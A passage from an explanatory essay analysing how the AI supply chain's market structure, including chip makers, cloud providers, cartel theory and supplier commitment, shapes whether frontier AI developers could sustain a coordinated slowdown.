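# How the market structure of the AI supply chain affects whether developers can slow down together

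## What a coordinated slowdown is and how the AI supply chain works

A coordinated slowdown of artificial intelligence (AI) is an arrangement in which several developers limit the pace of their most advanced work under shared conditions. If that work stops altogether, the slowdown is a pause. The companies concerned are the frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train models at or near the highest current capability. In September 2026, the four biggest of them endorsed a slower pace within a nine-hour span, as Berkowitz reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). Acting on the endorsement is harder because a developer that slows alone loses ground to those that do not, so each has a reason to wait for the others.

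Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) concedes that one lab could pause immediately, but that the main effect would be to change which company leads. According to *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a lab that paused alone could lose years of work and its place at the frontier without making the world safer. That may be slightly too pessimistic. In the economic model of *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a catastrophe at any lab destroys every lab's future, while the commercial prize depends on who arrives first. When one lab slows to the pace that would be best for all of them, its rivals slow too, but only part of the way.

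In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extreme technological risks, published an open letter that asked all labs to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused. People often cite this as proof that labs struggle to coordinate. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) attributes it to mistrust, because no lab could be confident that the others would follow. Another explanation is that labs saw little use in pausing. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has since written that a pause made little sense then because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach safety researchers much. A lab that held this view would have carried on even if it had trusted its rivals.

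### Four forms of slowdown

Felstead describes a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops work on it, and the other developers, once notified, stop work on similar models. Work resumes when the model meets defined safety thresholds.

A unilateral pause is one that a developer adopts without anyone else's consent and can drop at any time. Anthropic took a milder step of this kind in November 2026. It said it would wait 14 days before letting a new frontier model help build the next one, and it delayed pretraining, the first large stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, according to Parekh's newsletter post *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026).

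In an agreement among developers, the companies promise one another to stop. According to Anthropic's essay, a meaningful agreement would require well-resourced labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions, a way for each to verify that the others have stopped, and rules on what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who adjudicates. The obvious danger is defection, in which a company breaks the agreement, openly or in secret, while others keep it. Anthropic describes the incentive to defect quietly as enormous, since whoever continues could inherit the lead. How much a defector gains depends on the detection lag, the time between the breach and when the others can respond.

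A third party can manage the slowdown instead. In the version Felstead discusses, each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses. The developers make no direct promises to each other, but one firm's failed test still holds back another firm's product. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed a more limited role for outsiders, in which "embedded evaluators" with the access of an employee verify that a company keeps its commitments. A chip maker or cloud company could also act as the third party by refusing to serve a developer that breaks the rules. Whether it is able and willing to do so depends on the structure of the market.

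Finally, a law can impose the restraint. Felstead considers a statute the cleanest solution, because a company that obeys a legal duty is not conspiring with its competitors. He also considers it the least likely solution in the near term. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) asked for legislation that includes speed limits on AI that improves AI. He proposes a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, several times longer than the one Anthropic adopted alone. He calls a pause infeasible and undesirable. A national law binds only the developers within its reach, so a government that slows its own industry has the same worry about foreign rivals that a company has about domestic ones.

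### What a slowdown could limit

Training compute, the processing power that goes into making a model, leaves the largest physical trace. It is usually measured in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip released in 2022. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how small a data centre can be before outsiders can no longer detect it. A site with the power of 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers, which are unusual on such a small building, so satellites can usually find it. At 1,000 H100s the cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or supermarket, and at 100 the whole facility fits in a 12-metre container. The 10,000 figure rests on one open-source analysis. Koopmanschap and Barten say that intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites, but that deliberate concealment could hide sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

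From orbit, a data centre that trains a new model looks much like one that answers customers' questions, so a limit on training needs inspectors or records as well as satellites. Such a limit also becomes harder to maintain over time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models two countries that freeze AI capabilities while their compute keeps growing, so a secret advance needs less and less time to reach the frozen frontier.

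Research is much harder to monitor. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a study of the algorithmic innovations behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Around half of them took less computing capacity than eight H100 chips to develop, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. Monitoring is easier when developers test promising ideas on larger, more visible clusters, which they have to do because many ideas that work in small experiments fail at scale. It also helps that perhaps only tens of thousands of people are able to advance the frontier. This will help less as AI systems take over the research, because anyone who holds a system can copy it, and copies are harder to find than people.

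A limit on automated AI research would therefore depend on information from inside the company. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) describes one possible measure, the split of a company's compute between its own AI agents, its experiments and its customers. Companies probably track this split closely to manage their costs, but outsiders can only estimate it roughly from spending.

Releases are the easiest thing to observe because they are public, but delaying them is a weak way to slow development. A company can withhold a model from customers and still use it internally, including to build the next model. Lawyers now treat this "internal deployment" as a separate issue, as in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), a study of the European Union's AI law. Rivals who agreed only to delay releases could keep racing in private.

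### The layers of the supply chain

Compute is the most visible of these inputs and comes from a few suppliers. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) call an organisation upstream of another if it provides inputs that materially enable the other's AI work, and they call the recipient downstream. The terms are relative, so a cloud company is downstream of a chip maker and upstream of a model developer.

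Lithography machines, which project circuit patterns onto silicon discs called wafers, are furthest upstream in the supply chain. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the machines that use it, so a chip factory that loses access to ASML has no other supplier for them.

Chip factories, or fabs, turn the wafers into logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) dominates advanced chipmaking, though Samsung, Intel and China's SMIC also run advanced fabs. Customers would have to rework a chip to switch fabs, because each fab supplies designers with its own design kit, as Scher notes. TSMC also dominates advanced packaging, the step that joins logic dies and memory into one unit, and Koopmanschap and Barten see no current alternative at comparable scale. They think nobody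 could build a secret fab for frontier AI chips today, because it would be too large and complex.

High-bandwidth memory sits next to the logic dies and supplies data fast enough to keep them busy. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, lists it, logic dies and packaging as the three critical inputs to a frontier chip. A designer who lacks any one of them cannot use the other two. The 2026 shortage showed how hard memory is to replace. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*, all three makers had effectively sold out, and large customers reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and even the ASML machines for them.

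Chip designers design processors and usually leave the manufacturing to a fab. The best known is Nvidia, whose graphics processors were originally meant for images but suit AI because they perform many calculations at once. Chip design is easier to enter than fabrication. Google and Amazon, which started in other businesses, now design their own AI chips. But a new designer has to compete with Nvidia for packaging and memory, and its potential customers have years of software written for Nvidia's chips.

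Cloud companies install the chips in data centres, supply the power and cooling, and rent out the capacity. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, identify Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud as the dominant firms in this layer. A small customer can move between them with some effort, but a frontier developer needs so much capacity that it has to reserve it years ahead. *Who Can Say No?* cites an estimate by The Information, a technology news outlet, that Anthropic entered compute agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. No other provider could take over commitments of that size at short notice.

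Model developers combine compute, data and research into models. Some sell access and keep the model on their own servers. Others publish the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, for anyone to download and modify. The cost of training keeps most firms from building frontier models. Application builders can often switch from one model to another, but developers can't switch chips as easily.

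Restraint through suppliers is plausible because the upstream end of the chain is narrow. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that governments could halt the production of new AI chips if they had to, because so few fabs, packaging plants and memory makers exist. A halt would not affect the chips already in use. Of the 20.2 million AI chips in Epoch AI's data, 15.7 million have a known corporate owner. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest, but that on the order of a million would remain unaccounted for.

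### Concentration, integration and the likeness to a cartel

One of the two market features that matter most for a supplier's power to restrain its customers is horizontal concentration, which means that few firms supply one layer of the chain. In an extreme case, one company, Ash, makes every advanced chip and sells to four developers. If Ash halves its deliveries to all four, their stocks of chips grow more slowly without any of them signing an agreement, provided that Ash resists the temptation to sell extra chips on the side. If there were ten chip makers, a developer that Ash turned away would buy from one of the other nine.

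Suppose Ash buys Birch, one of the four developers. Ash then owns two successive layers of the supply chain, which is called vertical integration, and it profits whenever Birch gets ahead. It can order Birch to slow down without a contract. But when Ash cuts deliveries to the other three developers, they have good reason to suspect that Birch is still getting chips, and they will be less willing to accept Ash as a referee.

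The actual industry has both features. Gambacorta and Shreeti (2025), economists associated with the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), list high fixed costs, economies of scale and network effects among the forces that shape these markets. All three favour large firms. Central Banking's *US firms dominate entire AI supply chains* reports that a later BIS bulletin found large US technology companies operating in every layer of the chain. Google, for instance, designs chips, runs a cloud and trains frontier models.

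The developers' side of a coordinated slowdown looks like a cartel, a group of competitors who agree to limit what they produce or fix what they charge. When oil producers agree to pump less, for example, the price rises, and each producer would then like to pump a little more than it promised. In a coordinated slowdown, developers agree to release new models more slowly, and each would gain by going faster than it promised. The aim may be quite different, since an oil cartel wants a higher price and a slowdown may be meant to protect people who never buy an AI product. But a slowdown still has to solve the cartel's problems of detecting cheating, penalizing it and coping with producers who never joined. Felstead adds a legal problem: the commitments, notification, verification and penalties that would make a pause work would also prove to a court that competitors had agreed to restrict output.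 A good purpose can't be taken on trust either, because slower competition can benefit the firms that propose it.

Cheating may be harder to recover from in an AI slowdown than in an oil cartel. An oil producer that catches a cheat can usually pump more the next month and win its customers back, but a developer that uncovers a rival's secret training run may find the rival already using its better model to help build the next one.

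### The evidence

Because the incentives are so similar, much of what economists know about cartels bears on AI. Some of this knowledge is theoretical, and theorists have begun to model AI itself. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that choose at every moment how fast to go, from zero (a pause) to one (a flat-out race). In laboratory experiments, volunteers play firms that can collude and cheat. Historians and economists have records of real cartels, including some that a supplier, a customer or a state policed, and courts have ruled on agreements to hold back technology. Measurements of the AI supply chain show who could enforce an agreement today, and US export controls on chips provide a partial test of enforcement through suppliers.

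There has been no lasting, verified slowdown of frontier AI, so much of the case rests on theory and on comparison with other industries. The closest example so far is Anthropic's delay in pretraining, which involves one company and was due to run from November 2026 to January.

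## Theory: when rival developers would keep to a slowdown

Much of what economists know about defection comes from the study of price-fixing. In *A Theory of Oligopoly*, Stigler (1964) argued that every price agreement needs enforcement, because a firm earns more by secretly breaking the agreement than by keeping it. He concluded that enforcement consists mainly of detection, since rivals who discover a price cut match it and remove the cheat's advantage. A cartel that detects cheating slowly has to keep its price close to the competitive level, so that firms gain little by cheating. For AI developers, the equivalent is a slowdown so mild that they gain little by breaking it.

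Secret cheating on an agreement is easier to detect when more people know about it. Stigler calculated that if a rival has a 1% chance of hearing about any single price cut, it has a 63% chance of hearing about at least one of a hundred. Similarly, if each of a hundred employees had an independent 1% chance of revealing a secret training run, there would be a 63% chance that it came out. With a team of ten, the chance would be about 10%.

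Detecting a breach deters cheating only if a penalty follows. Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, gave the standard account of such a penalty. The firms in his model compete repeatedly, with no known last round. Each keeps to the agreement as long as everyone else has, and after a breach they all go back to competing. Economists call this a trigger strategy. The agreement needs no court to enforce it, because a firm that cheats loses future profit.

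### The compliance condition

Suppose a developer earns C in each period while everyone complies, D while it alone defects, and N once the agreement has collapsed and everyone races. Its discount factor, δ, is the weight it puts on next period's profit, so at δ = 0.9 a profit of 10 next period counts as 9 today. The detection lag is k periods.

Complying forever is worth C + δC + δ²C and so on, which adds up to C/(1 − δ). Defecting brings D for k periods and N in every period after that, for a total of [D(1 − δᵏ) + δᵏN]/(1 − δ). Complying is at least as good when C ≥ D(1 − δᵏ) + δᵏN, which rearranges to:

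δᵏ ≥ (D − C)/(D − N)

The top of the fraction is the cheat's extra profit in each period before discovery. The bottom is how far its profit falls afterwards.

Suppose a developer earns C = 10 per period while all comply, D = 18 while it cheats and rivals have not yet responded, and N = 6 after they respond. If rivals respond after one period, the critical discount factor is (D − C)/(D − N) = 8/12, or 0.667. If they take four periods, it is the fourth root of that, about 0.904. A developer with a discount factor of 0.9 would comply if rivals respond after one period, because complying is worth 100 and cheating 72. It would cheat if they take four, because cheating is then worth 101.3, slightly more than complying.

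Whether firms can meet a critical factor of 0.904 depends heavily on the length of a period. If a period is a month, the factor compounds to only about 0.30 over a year, and few companies care that little about next year's profit. On these numbers, a firm that discounts the future at 10% a year could tolerate a detection lag of more than four years. Slow detection becomes a serious problem when a firm expects the race to end soon. If the same firm sees an even chance each year that the race will be decided, its yearly weight on future profit falls to about 0.45, and the longest lag it can tolerate is around six months.

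Detection may also be random. Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, gives the exact condition under which a trigger arrangement holds when a breach has a fixed probability of setting off an alarm each period. With the profits above and a discount factor of 0.9, that probability must be at least 22%. At 22%, the alarm takes four and a half periods on average and the agreement still holds, whereas it fails if detection is certain to come after four periods. The chance of being caught early strongly deters cheating, so inspections at random times deter better than equally frequent ones on a known schedule. Dasdan's arrangement has no false alarms, and he notes that nobody has measured discount factors or detection probabilities for AI.

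### A lead that lasts

In the basic model of collusion, a firm that cheats keeps its advantage only until its rivals find out. Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003) explain in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission, that innovation makes collusion harder to sustain, because a firm that makes a drastic innovation has less to gain from future collusion and its rivals can do less to hurt it.

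To see how much this matters, suppose that one undetected period of racing gives the defector a probability p of a decisive lead, worth 500 from the next period on. If it fails to get the lead, it earns the usual 6 per period after the collapse, which is worth 60. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a detection lag of one period:

- Complying is worth 10/0.1 = 100.
- Defecting is worth 18 + 0.9 × [(1 − p) × 60 + p × 500], which simplifies to 72 + 396p.
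- The two are equal when p = 28/396, or about 7%.

Above 7%, the agreement fails even though rivals detect a breach as fast as the model allows. If the prize is worth 5,000, the limit drops to about 0.6%.

A fragile cartel usually holds better when its members are more patient. Fudenberg and Maskin proved in 1986 that sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any outcome that gives each of them more than the minimum the others can hold it to. Patience helps less when defecting can win a lasting lead, because a patient firm also values the lead more. If the prize of 500 comes as a profit of 50 in every future period, even a firm that values the distant future almost as much as the present will defect once p exceeds about 9%.

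A slowdown therefore depends on keeping p small. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a study of chips with built-in compliance controls, similarly concludes that the most stable agreement between two states is the one that gives the first defector the smallest increase in its chance of winning. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the cheat's lead grows in proportion to the time the cheating goes undetected. If the agreed pace is half of full speed, a firm that races unnoticed for four months gains a lead of two months of full-speed work, and it keeps that lead when its rival starts racing too.

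Over time p can also rise by itself. *Agreements Have a Clock* gives an example in which two countries have paused, computing power doubles every six months, and the follower starts six months behind. At the beginning of the pause, the follower would need 12 months of secret work to catch the leader, but two years later it would need only 5.7. As the time left to respond shrinks, the two countries have to pay for more monitoring, and after 18.9 months the necessary monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth to them. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to 31.8 months, while doubling it means the agreement never works. The scenario is illustrative, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than the number of months.

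### More firms, unequal firms and outsiders

Price competition gives the simplest account of why the number of firms matters. Suppose n identical firms share a monopoly profit equally, and a firm that slightly undercuts the others takes the whole market until they respond. A firm that complies earns 1/n of the profit in each period, while a firm that cheats earns all of it once and nothing in the price war that follows. The compliance condition then gives a critical discount factor of 1 − 1/n. This rises from 0.5 for two firms to 0.75 for four and 0.9 for ten, because with more firms each has a smaller share to protect and more customers to win by cheating.

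The formula probably exaggerates the difficulty for AI developers, since a lab that breaks a slowdown does not take every customer at once, but a slowdown should still be harder to keep with more developers. *Tacit Collusion, Firm Asymmetries and Numbers* (Davies, Olczak and Coles, 2007) examines the European Commission's merger decisions and finds that the Commission saw collusion without an explicit agreement almost only in markets with two firms of similar size. An open agreement with inspectors could presumably include more firms.

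If the firms are unequal, the smallest is usually the first to cheat. Ivaldi and colleagues show that a firm with a share s of the collusive profit needs a discount factor of at least 1 − s to keep colluding, so a firm with half the market needs 0.5 and one with a tenth needs 0.9. They add that unequal shares often reflect deeper differences in cost or quality, and that these differences are much of what makes collusion harder.

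Races for capability complicate this result. Cartels work better when their members are alike, but rivals with similar capabilities can overtake each other quickly. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, giving the follower as much computing power as the leader cuts its initial catch-up time from 12 months to 4.4, and deterring it from breaking the agreement then takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. A wide gap is also risky, because a laggard is tempted to cut corners to catch up. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) points out this risk, but also that a frontrunner may pause from a position of strength. So the developers in second and third place are likely to need the most monitoring, and a developer with a large lead may be able to slow down first.

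Outsiders weaken an agreement by taking part of the reward for keeping it. Ivaldi and colleagues model two firms whose collusive profit disappears in any period when a newcomer enters. If the chance of entry is 50% each period, the critical discount factor rises from 0.5 to 0.667. Similarly, if an outsider in the first example expands while the members hold back, and this cuts the profit from complying from 10 to 8 with the other two figures unchanged, the critical factor rises from 0.667 to 0.833. Members then become more likely to cheat on each other, even if none of them fears the outsider.

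### False alarms and tempting moments

Firms often have to guess whether a rival has cheated. *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) compares this to a game of dice. A player who expects to lose 15 rounds out of 50 and loses 20 may be unlucky, or the die may be loaded.

In 1984 Edward Green and Robert Porter analysed how firms can collude when they can't tell whether a rival has cheated, and Ivaldi and colleagues present a simplified version. Two firms each see only their own sales, and sometimes demand vanishes for a period. A firm that sells nothing can't tell whether the market collapsed or its rival undercut it. If it always assumed the market had collapsed, the rival could cheat without being punished. The firms therefore start a price war whenever one of them sells nothing, keep it going just long enough to make cheating unprofitable, and then return to the high price.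 Price wars break out even though nobody has cheated. If demand vanishes in one period out of five, the critical discount factor rises from 0.5 to 0.625, and if it vanishes in half of all periods, this kind of collusion is impossible.

When a rival releases an unexpectedly good model, other AI developers might not know whether it came from a secret training run or from a clever idea that broke no rule. Since even a short race could give someone a lasting lead, they would need good evidence before responding by racing, and gathering it would lengthen the time it takes to detect cheating.

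The temptation to cheat also changes over time. Julio Rotemberg and Garth Saloner showed in 1986 that collusion is hardest to sustain in a boom, when the gain from cheating is unusually high but the punishment, which comes in more ordinary times, is no larger than before. In Ivaldi and colleagues' version, demand is randomly 50% above or below its average, and the critical discount factor rises from 0.5 to 0.6. Steady growth makes collusion easier to sustain because future profits are larger than present ones.

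Developers would be most tempted to break a slowdown when a model is about to become good enough to speed up research on its successor. A cartel can survive a boom by temporarily lowering its price, which reduces the reward for cheating. The equivalent for developers would be to loosen the slowdown just as models become most powerful, when its supporters would most want it to hold.

### Research cartels and safety races

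Price cartels are an imperfect model for firms that agree about research. Claude d'Aspremont and Alexis Jacquemin published the standard model of research agreements in 1988. Two firms do research to lower their costs, part of what each learns leaks to the other, and then they compete for customers. A firm that decides alone ignores the business its research takes from its rival, which pushes it to do more research than is best for the two firms together. It also ignores the benefit its rival gets from the leaks, which pushes it to do less. Firms that choose their research together take both effects into account, so cooperation reduces research when less than half of each firm's results leak and increases it when more than half do.

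AI developers learn a lot from each other. In the calibration of *Agreements Have a Clock*, 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, although this figure is fitted to a scenario and doesn't measure the leak as d'Aspremont and Jacquemin define it. If leaks are large, a joint research programme could speed AI up, so a slowdown agreement would have to limit the pace directly.

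*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competition affects safety when n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise. A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that built it and 1 − e to every other team, where e measures the enmity between teams.

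Suppose n teams choose the same safety level s, and no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. A team that lowers its safety slightly raises its probability of winning by 1/μ per unit of safety given up. Each win is worth s × e more to the team than a rival's win, where e is the enmity between teams. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case lowering safety only raises the risk of disaster. The two effects balance at s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. With μ = 1 and full enmity (e = 1), two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%, while four teams choose 0.25, so the chance is 75%. If two teams have only half the enmity, they take every precaution.

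Armstrong and colleagues also found that information can increase the risk of disaster. In the same two-team example, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% when the teams know each other's capabilities. Monitoring a slowdown is still useful because it lets developers respond to what others do, whereas the teams in this example choose a safety level only once. But the result is a reason for inspectors to report whether a lab is complying without publishing exactly how far ahead it is.

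*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) supports the earlier finding about the number of firms. In its model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety as they pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI). When the same resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes into speed and the risk of disaster rises. Above a critical market size, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them, so an enforceable agreement could benefit the firms as well as the public.

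### When everyone shares the disaster

Members of an ordinary cartel comply only to protect their profits, but developers who fear a catastrophe have another reason to comply. To add this to the example, suppose that every period in which anyone races carries a 10% chance of a disaster that ends all future profits, and that winning the prize of 500 ends the danger. Racing after the agreement collapses is then worth about 32 instead of 60, and the probability of a decisive lead needed to break the agreement rises from 7% to about 15%.

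Without the prize, fear of disaster can deter a developer from defecting even if nobody would ever find out. Defecting secretly gains 8 in the current period but risks future profits worth 90, so the expected loss exceeds the gain once the risk of disaster is above 8/90, or about 9% per period. But if a rival is already racing, the danger exists anyway and slowing down only gives up profit, so the best response is to race too. Economists call this an assurance game. It differs from a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does best by defecting whatever the other does.

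*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) builds its theory of AI competition around this distinction. When the risk is low compared with the profit from further development, a firm continues whatever its rival does. When the risk is high, a firm wants to stop if and only if its rival stops. The paper opens with an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and answered "I think so." Amodei agreed. Their answers fit an assurance game but are weak evidence of one, because a firm planning to cheat would say the same.

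In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the same two economists calculate how dangerous AI must be for a joint slowdown to be stable. They assume that a firm's profits grow with its own capability and shrink with its rival's, and that safety research advances at a fixed pace. When the danger is low, racing is the only stable outcome of the kind they study. At intermediate levels, racing is stable, and so is a joint slowdown if the detection lag is short enough. At high levels, the joint slowdown is stable at any lag. In one example with intermediate danger, a leader that slows down to let its rival catch up ends up about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced from the start, if the rival keeps racing. A firm could therefore lose little by testing its rival's intentions in some circumstances, but firms that expect a race will still race.

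Faster detection usually helps, but it can hurt when each firm worries that its rival may be a fanatic that never stops. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh find that better monitoring then tempts each firm to wait until it has seen the other stop. In their example, where a firm gives its rival only about an 8% chance of being rational, improving the monitoring at first eliminates the outcome in which both stop together, and only much faster monitoring makes it worthwhile for one of them to stop first. A common stopping date, backed by a public commitment, would reduce the temptation to wait but not remove the fear of a fanatic.

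The case for assurance also depends on the size of the prize. If the prize of 500 is restored in the example with a 10% risk of disaster, a firm that expects never to be caught would cheat for about a one in 300 chance of winning. If a period of secret racing gives a 7% chance of the prize, fear of disaster alone deters cheating only when the risk is about 29% per period or more. Detection therefore remains necessary unless firms believe the danger is extreme.

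Writers disagree about whether the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the race between countries as one, because the danger of falling behind a rival is immediate while the danger from misaligned AI lies in the future. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues the opposite and lets readers enter their own probability of doom. The disagreement is largely about that probability, and firms can disagree about it too. A developer that thinks the risk is negligible will see a prisoner's dilemma where a cautious rival sees an assurance game, and a single developer with that view can be enough to restart the race.

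Shared danger also makes the usual punishment, a return to racing, less believable. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, pointed out that players may not carry out a punishment that hurts them too. After a defection in the first example, every developer earns 6 by racing but could earn 10 by forgiving the cheat and resuming the slowdown. A cheat that expects to be forgiven in the next period gets 18 + 90 = 108, more than the 100 from complying. If racing also risks a catastrophe, the other developers have even more reason to forgive. They need a punishment that falls mainly on the cheat, such as a chip or cloud supplier cutting it off.

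## Theory: when a supplier can hold its customers to a slowdown

A supplier can punish a cheat without hurting the developers that kept to the agreement. Suppose one company provides the chips or cloud capacity that every developer needs, and stops serving any developer it catches racing. In the running example, where complying earns 10 per period and cheating earns 18, the cut-off lowers a cheat's per-period profit after detection from 6 to zero. The critical discount factor therefore falls from 8/12 (0.667) to 8/18 (0.444). With a detection lag of four periods, it falls from about 0.904 to 0.816. At that lag, a developer with a discount factor of 0.9 would cheat without the cut-off but complies with it, because cheating is then worth about 62 and complying is worth 100.

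This threat is also more credible than the threat of a race. The other developers can continue the slowdown and may win some of the cheating developer's customers, so they have little reason to forgive the cheating.

A cut-off does less to a developer that owns its chips, because those chips keep working. If the cheat can still earn 4 per period from its old chips, the critical discount factor is 8/14, or 0.571. A cloud company can switch off the capacity it rents out, while a chip maker can only withhold new deliveries. A lasting lead also weakens the threat. With the prize of 500 from the earlier example, the agreement now holds as long as one period of secret racing gives no more than an 18% chance of a decisive lead, up from 7%. With a prize of 5,000, the limit is still below 2%. Both limits assume the cheat collects the whole prize after losing its supplier, but a quick cut-off could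 take away much of it, because a developer needs chips to run a model as well as to train it.

If the threat works, the supplier never has to carry it out. But developers have to believe it would, even though a supplier makes its money by selling and the developer that most wants to race will probably pay the most for extra chips.

### The supplier's commitment problem

A supplier with no rivals has a selfish reason to limit its sales, because scarcity keeps the price up. But once it has sold to one customer, it gains by breaking that limit and secretly selling more to the next, at the first customer's expense. Economists call this the supplier's commitment problem. *Vertical Integration and Market Foreclosure* (Hart and Tirole, 1990) analyses it, and *A Primer on Foreclosure* (Rey and Tirole, 2006) gives the example of a patent owner who cannot charge much for a licence if they can go on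 to license every competitor.

In this example, Ash, the imaginary company that makes every advanced chip, makes its chips at no cost. Developers turn each chip into one unit of AI service. If they sell Q units in total, customers pay a price of P = 1 − Q. The industry therefore earns Q(1 − Q), which peaks at 1/4 when Q = 1/2. With two developers, Birch and Cedar, Ash would like to sell 1/4 of a unit to each, charge each 1/8 for it, and keep the full profit of 1/4.

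Now suppose Ash negotiates with each developer in secret, and Birch agrees to buy 1/4 for 0.125. Ash can then offer Cedar 3/8 instead of 1/4. Total sales rise to 5/8 and the price falls to 3/8, so Cedar's chips bring in about 0.141, all of which Ash can charge for. Birch's chips bring in only about 0.094, less than Birch paid. Birch can foresee this, so it refuses the original deal.

The bargaining settles at the point where no further secret deal pays. For two buyers, that means 1/3 each. Ash sells 2/3 in total and earns 2/9, or about 0.222. With n buyers, each gets 1/(n + 1), and Ash's profit is n/(n + 1)²:

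| Buyers | Total sold | Price | Ash's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any number, with a binding limit | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.25 |
| 2, in secret | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0.222 |
| 4, in secret | 4/5 | 1/5 | 0.16 |
| 10, in secret | 10/11 | 1/11 | 0.083 |

The result depends on what developers believe about their rivals' offers. Rey and Tirole assume "passive" beliefs, meaning that a developer that receives a surprising offer doesn't change its mind about what its rivals were offered. They find this plausible when the supplier produces to order, because Ash then has no reason to alter Cedar's deal when it alters Birch's. If each developer instead assumed that its rivals had received the same offer it did, Ash could sell 1/2 and keep the whole profit even with secret offers. *Bilateral Control with Vertical Contracts* examines more suspicious buyers, who assume that the supplier has also adjusted the other deals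 to its own advantage, and finds that suppliers still oversell in a broad range of cases.

A larger number of developers therefore weakens the supplier's restraint as well as their own.

A supplier might also welcome a limit that somebody else enforces. In the example with four developers, Ash earns 0.16 from unrestrained secret selling. Its earnings, Q(1 − Q), are also 0.16 when total sales Q are 0.2, so a regulator could cap sales at any level between 0.2 and 0.8 without making Ash worse off. A cap of 0.2 would cut sales by three quarters, and the higher price would make up for the lost volume. Real demand for chips may not follow a straight line, and the people who use AI would bear the cost. But a dominant chip maker might not fight a cap that applied to everyone and that the government enforced.

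### Ways for a supplier to bind itself

Public contracts solve the problem. If Birch can see what Cedar is buying, Birch will pay less when Cedar buys more, so Ash bears the cost of overselling. Ash can then supply both developers and still earn 1/4.

Rey and Tirole list several substitutes for full publicity. Ash could promise to pay Birch a large penalty if Cedar received more than its share. It could build a reputation for restraint over a long relationship, or run factories that visibly can't produce more than the limit. A law that forced Ash to offer every customer the same terms would also work, because Ash couldn't give one developer a secret discount. Rey and Tirole consider such a law misguided as competition policy, since it restores the monopoly power it is meant to fight. In a slowdown, the same effect would help Ash keep its promise.

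Leasing chips also helps a supplier hold its customers to a slowdown. Chips last for years, so the chips that Ash sells this year compete with those it sells next year, and buyers who expect it to flood the market will wait for lower prices. A company that leases its chips still owns the old ones, so it loses money itself if it floods the market. The supplier can also end a lease, which is useful in a slowdown.

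Finally, Ash could buy Birch. Every chip it sells to another developer then reduces its own subsidiary's earnings, so its most profitable plan is to supply 1/2 to Birch and nothing to anyone else, which again earns the full 1/4.

With four developers and secret contracts, each developer has 0.2 units of chips. After the merger, the industry's total falls from 0.8 to 0.5, but Birch's supply rises to 0.5. If the largest training run sets the pace at the frontier, Birch can now go faster than any developer could before, even though the industry uses fewer chips. A limit meant to slow development would therefore have to apply to each developer as well as to the total.

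### Suppliers that compete with their customers

Economists call it foreclosure when a supplier denies or degrades an input that a downstream firm needs. Rey and Tirole argue that a monopoly supplier often can't collect its monopoly profit because of the commitment problem, so it excludes some customers to protect power it would otherwise lose. Many had long doubted that foreclosure made business sense. The Chicago School, a group of economists and lawyers sceptical of antitrust enforcement, argued that a supply chain has only one monopoly profit, and that a monopoly supplier gains nothing by driving out customers because it can already collect that profit by charging a high price.

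A supplier can also profit by weakening rivals without driving them out. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, pointed out that a rival with higher costs immediately produces less and charges more, which benefits the firm that raised those costs. A firm that tries to ruin a rival by selling below cost has to take losses first.

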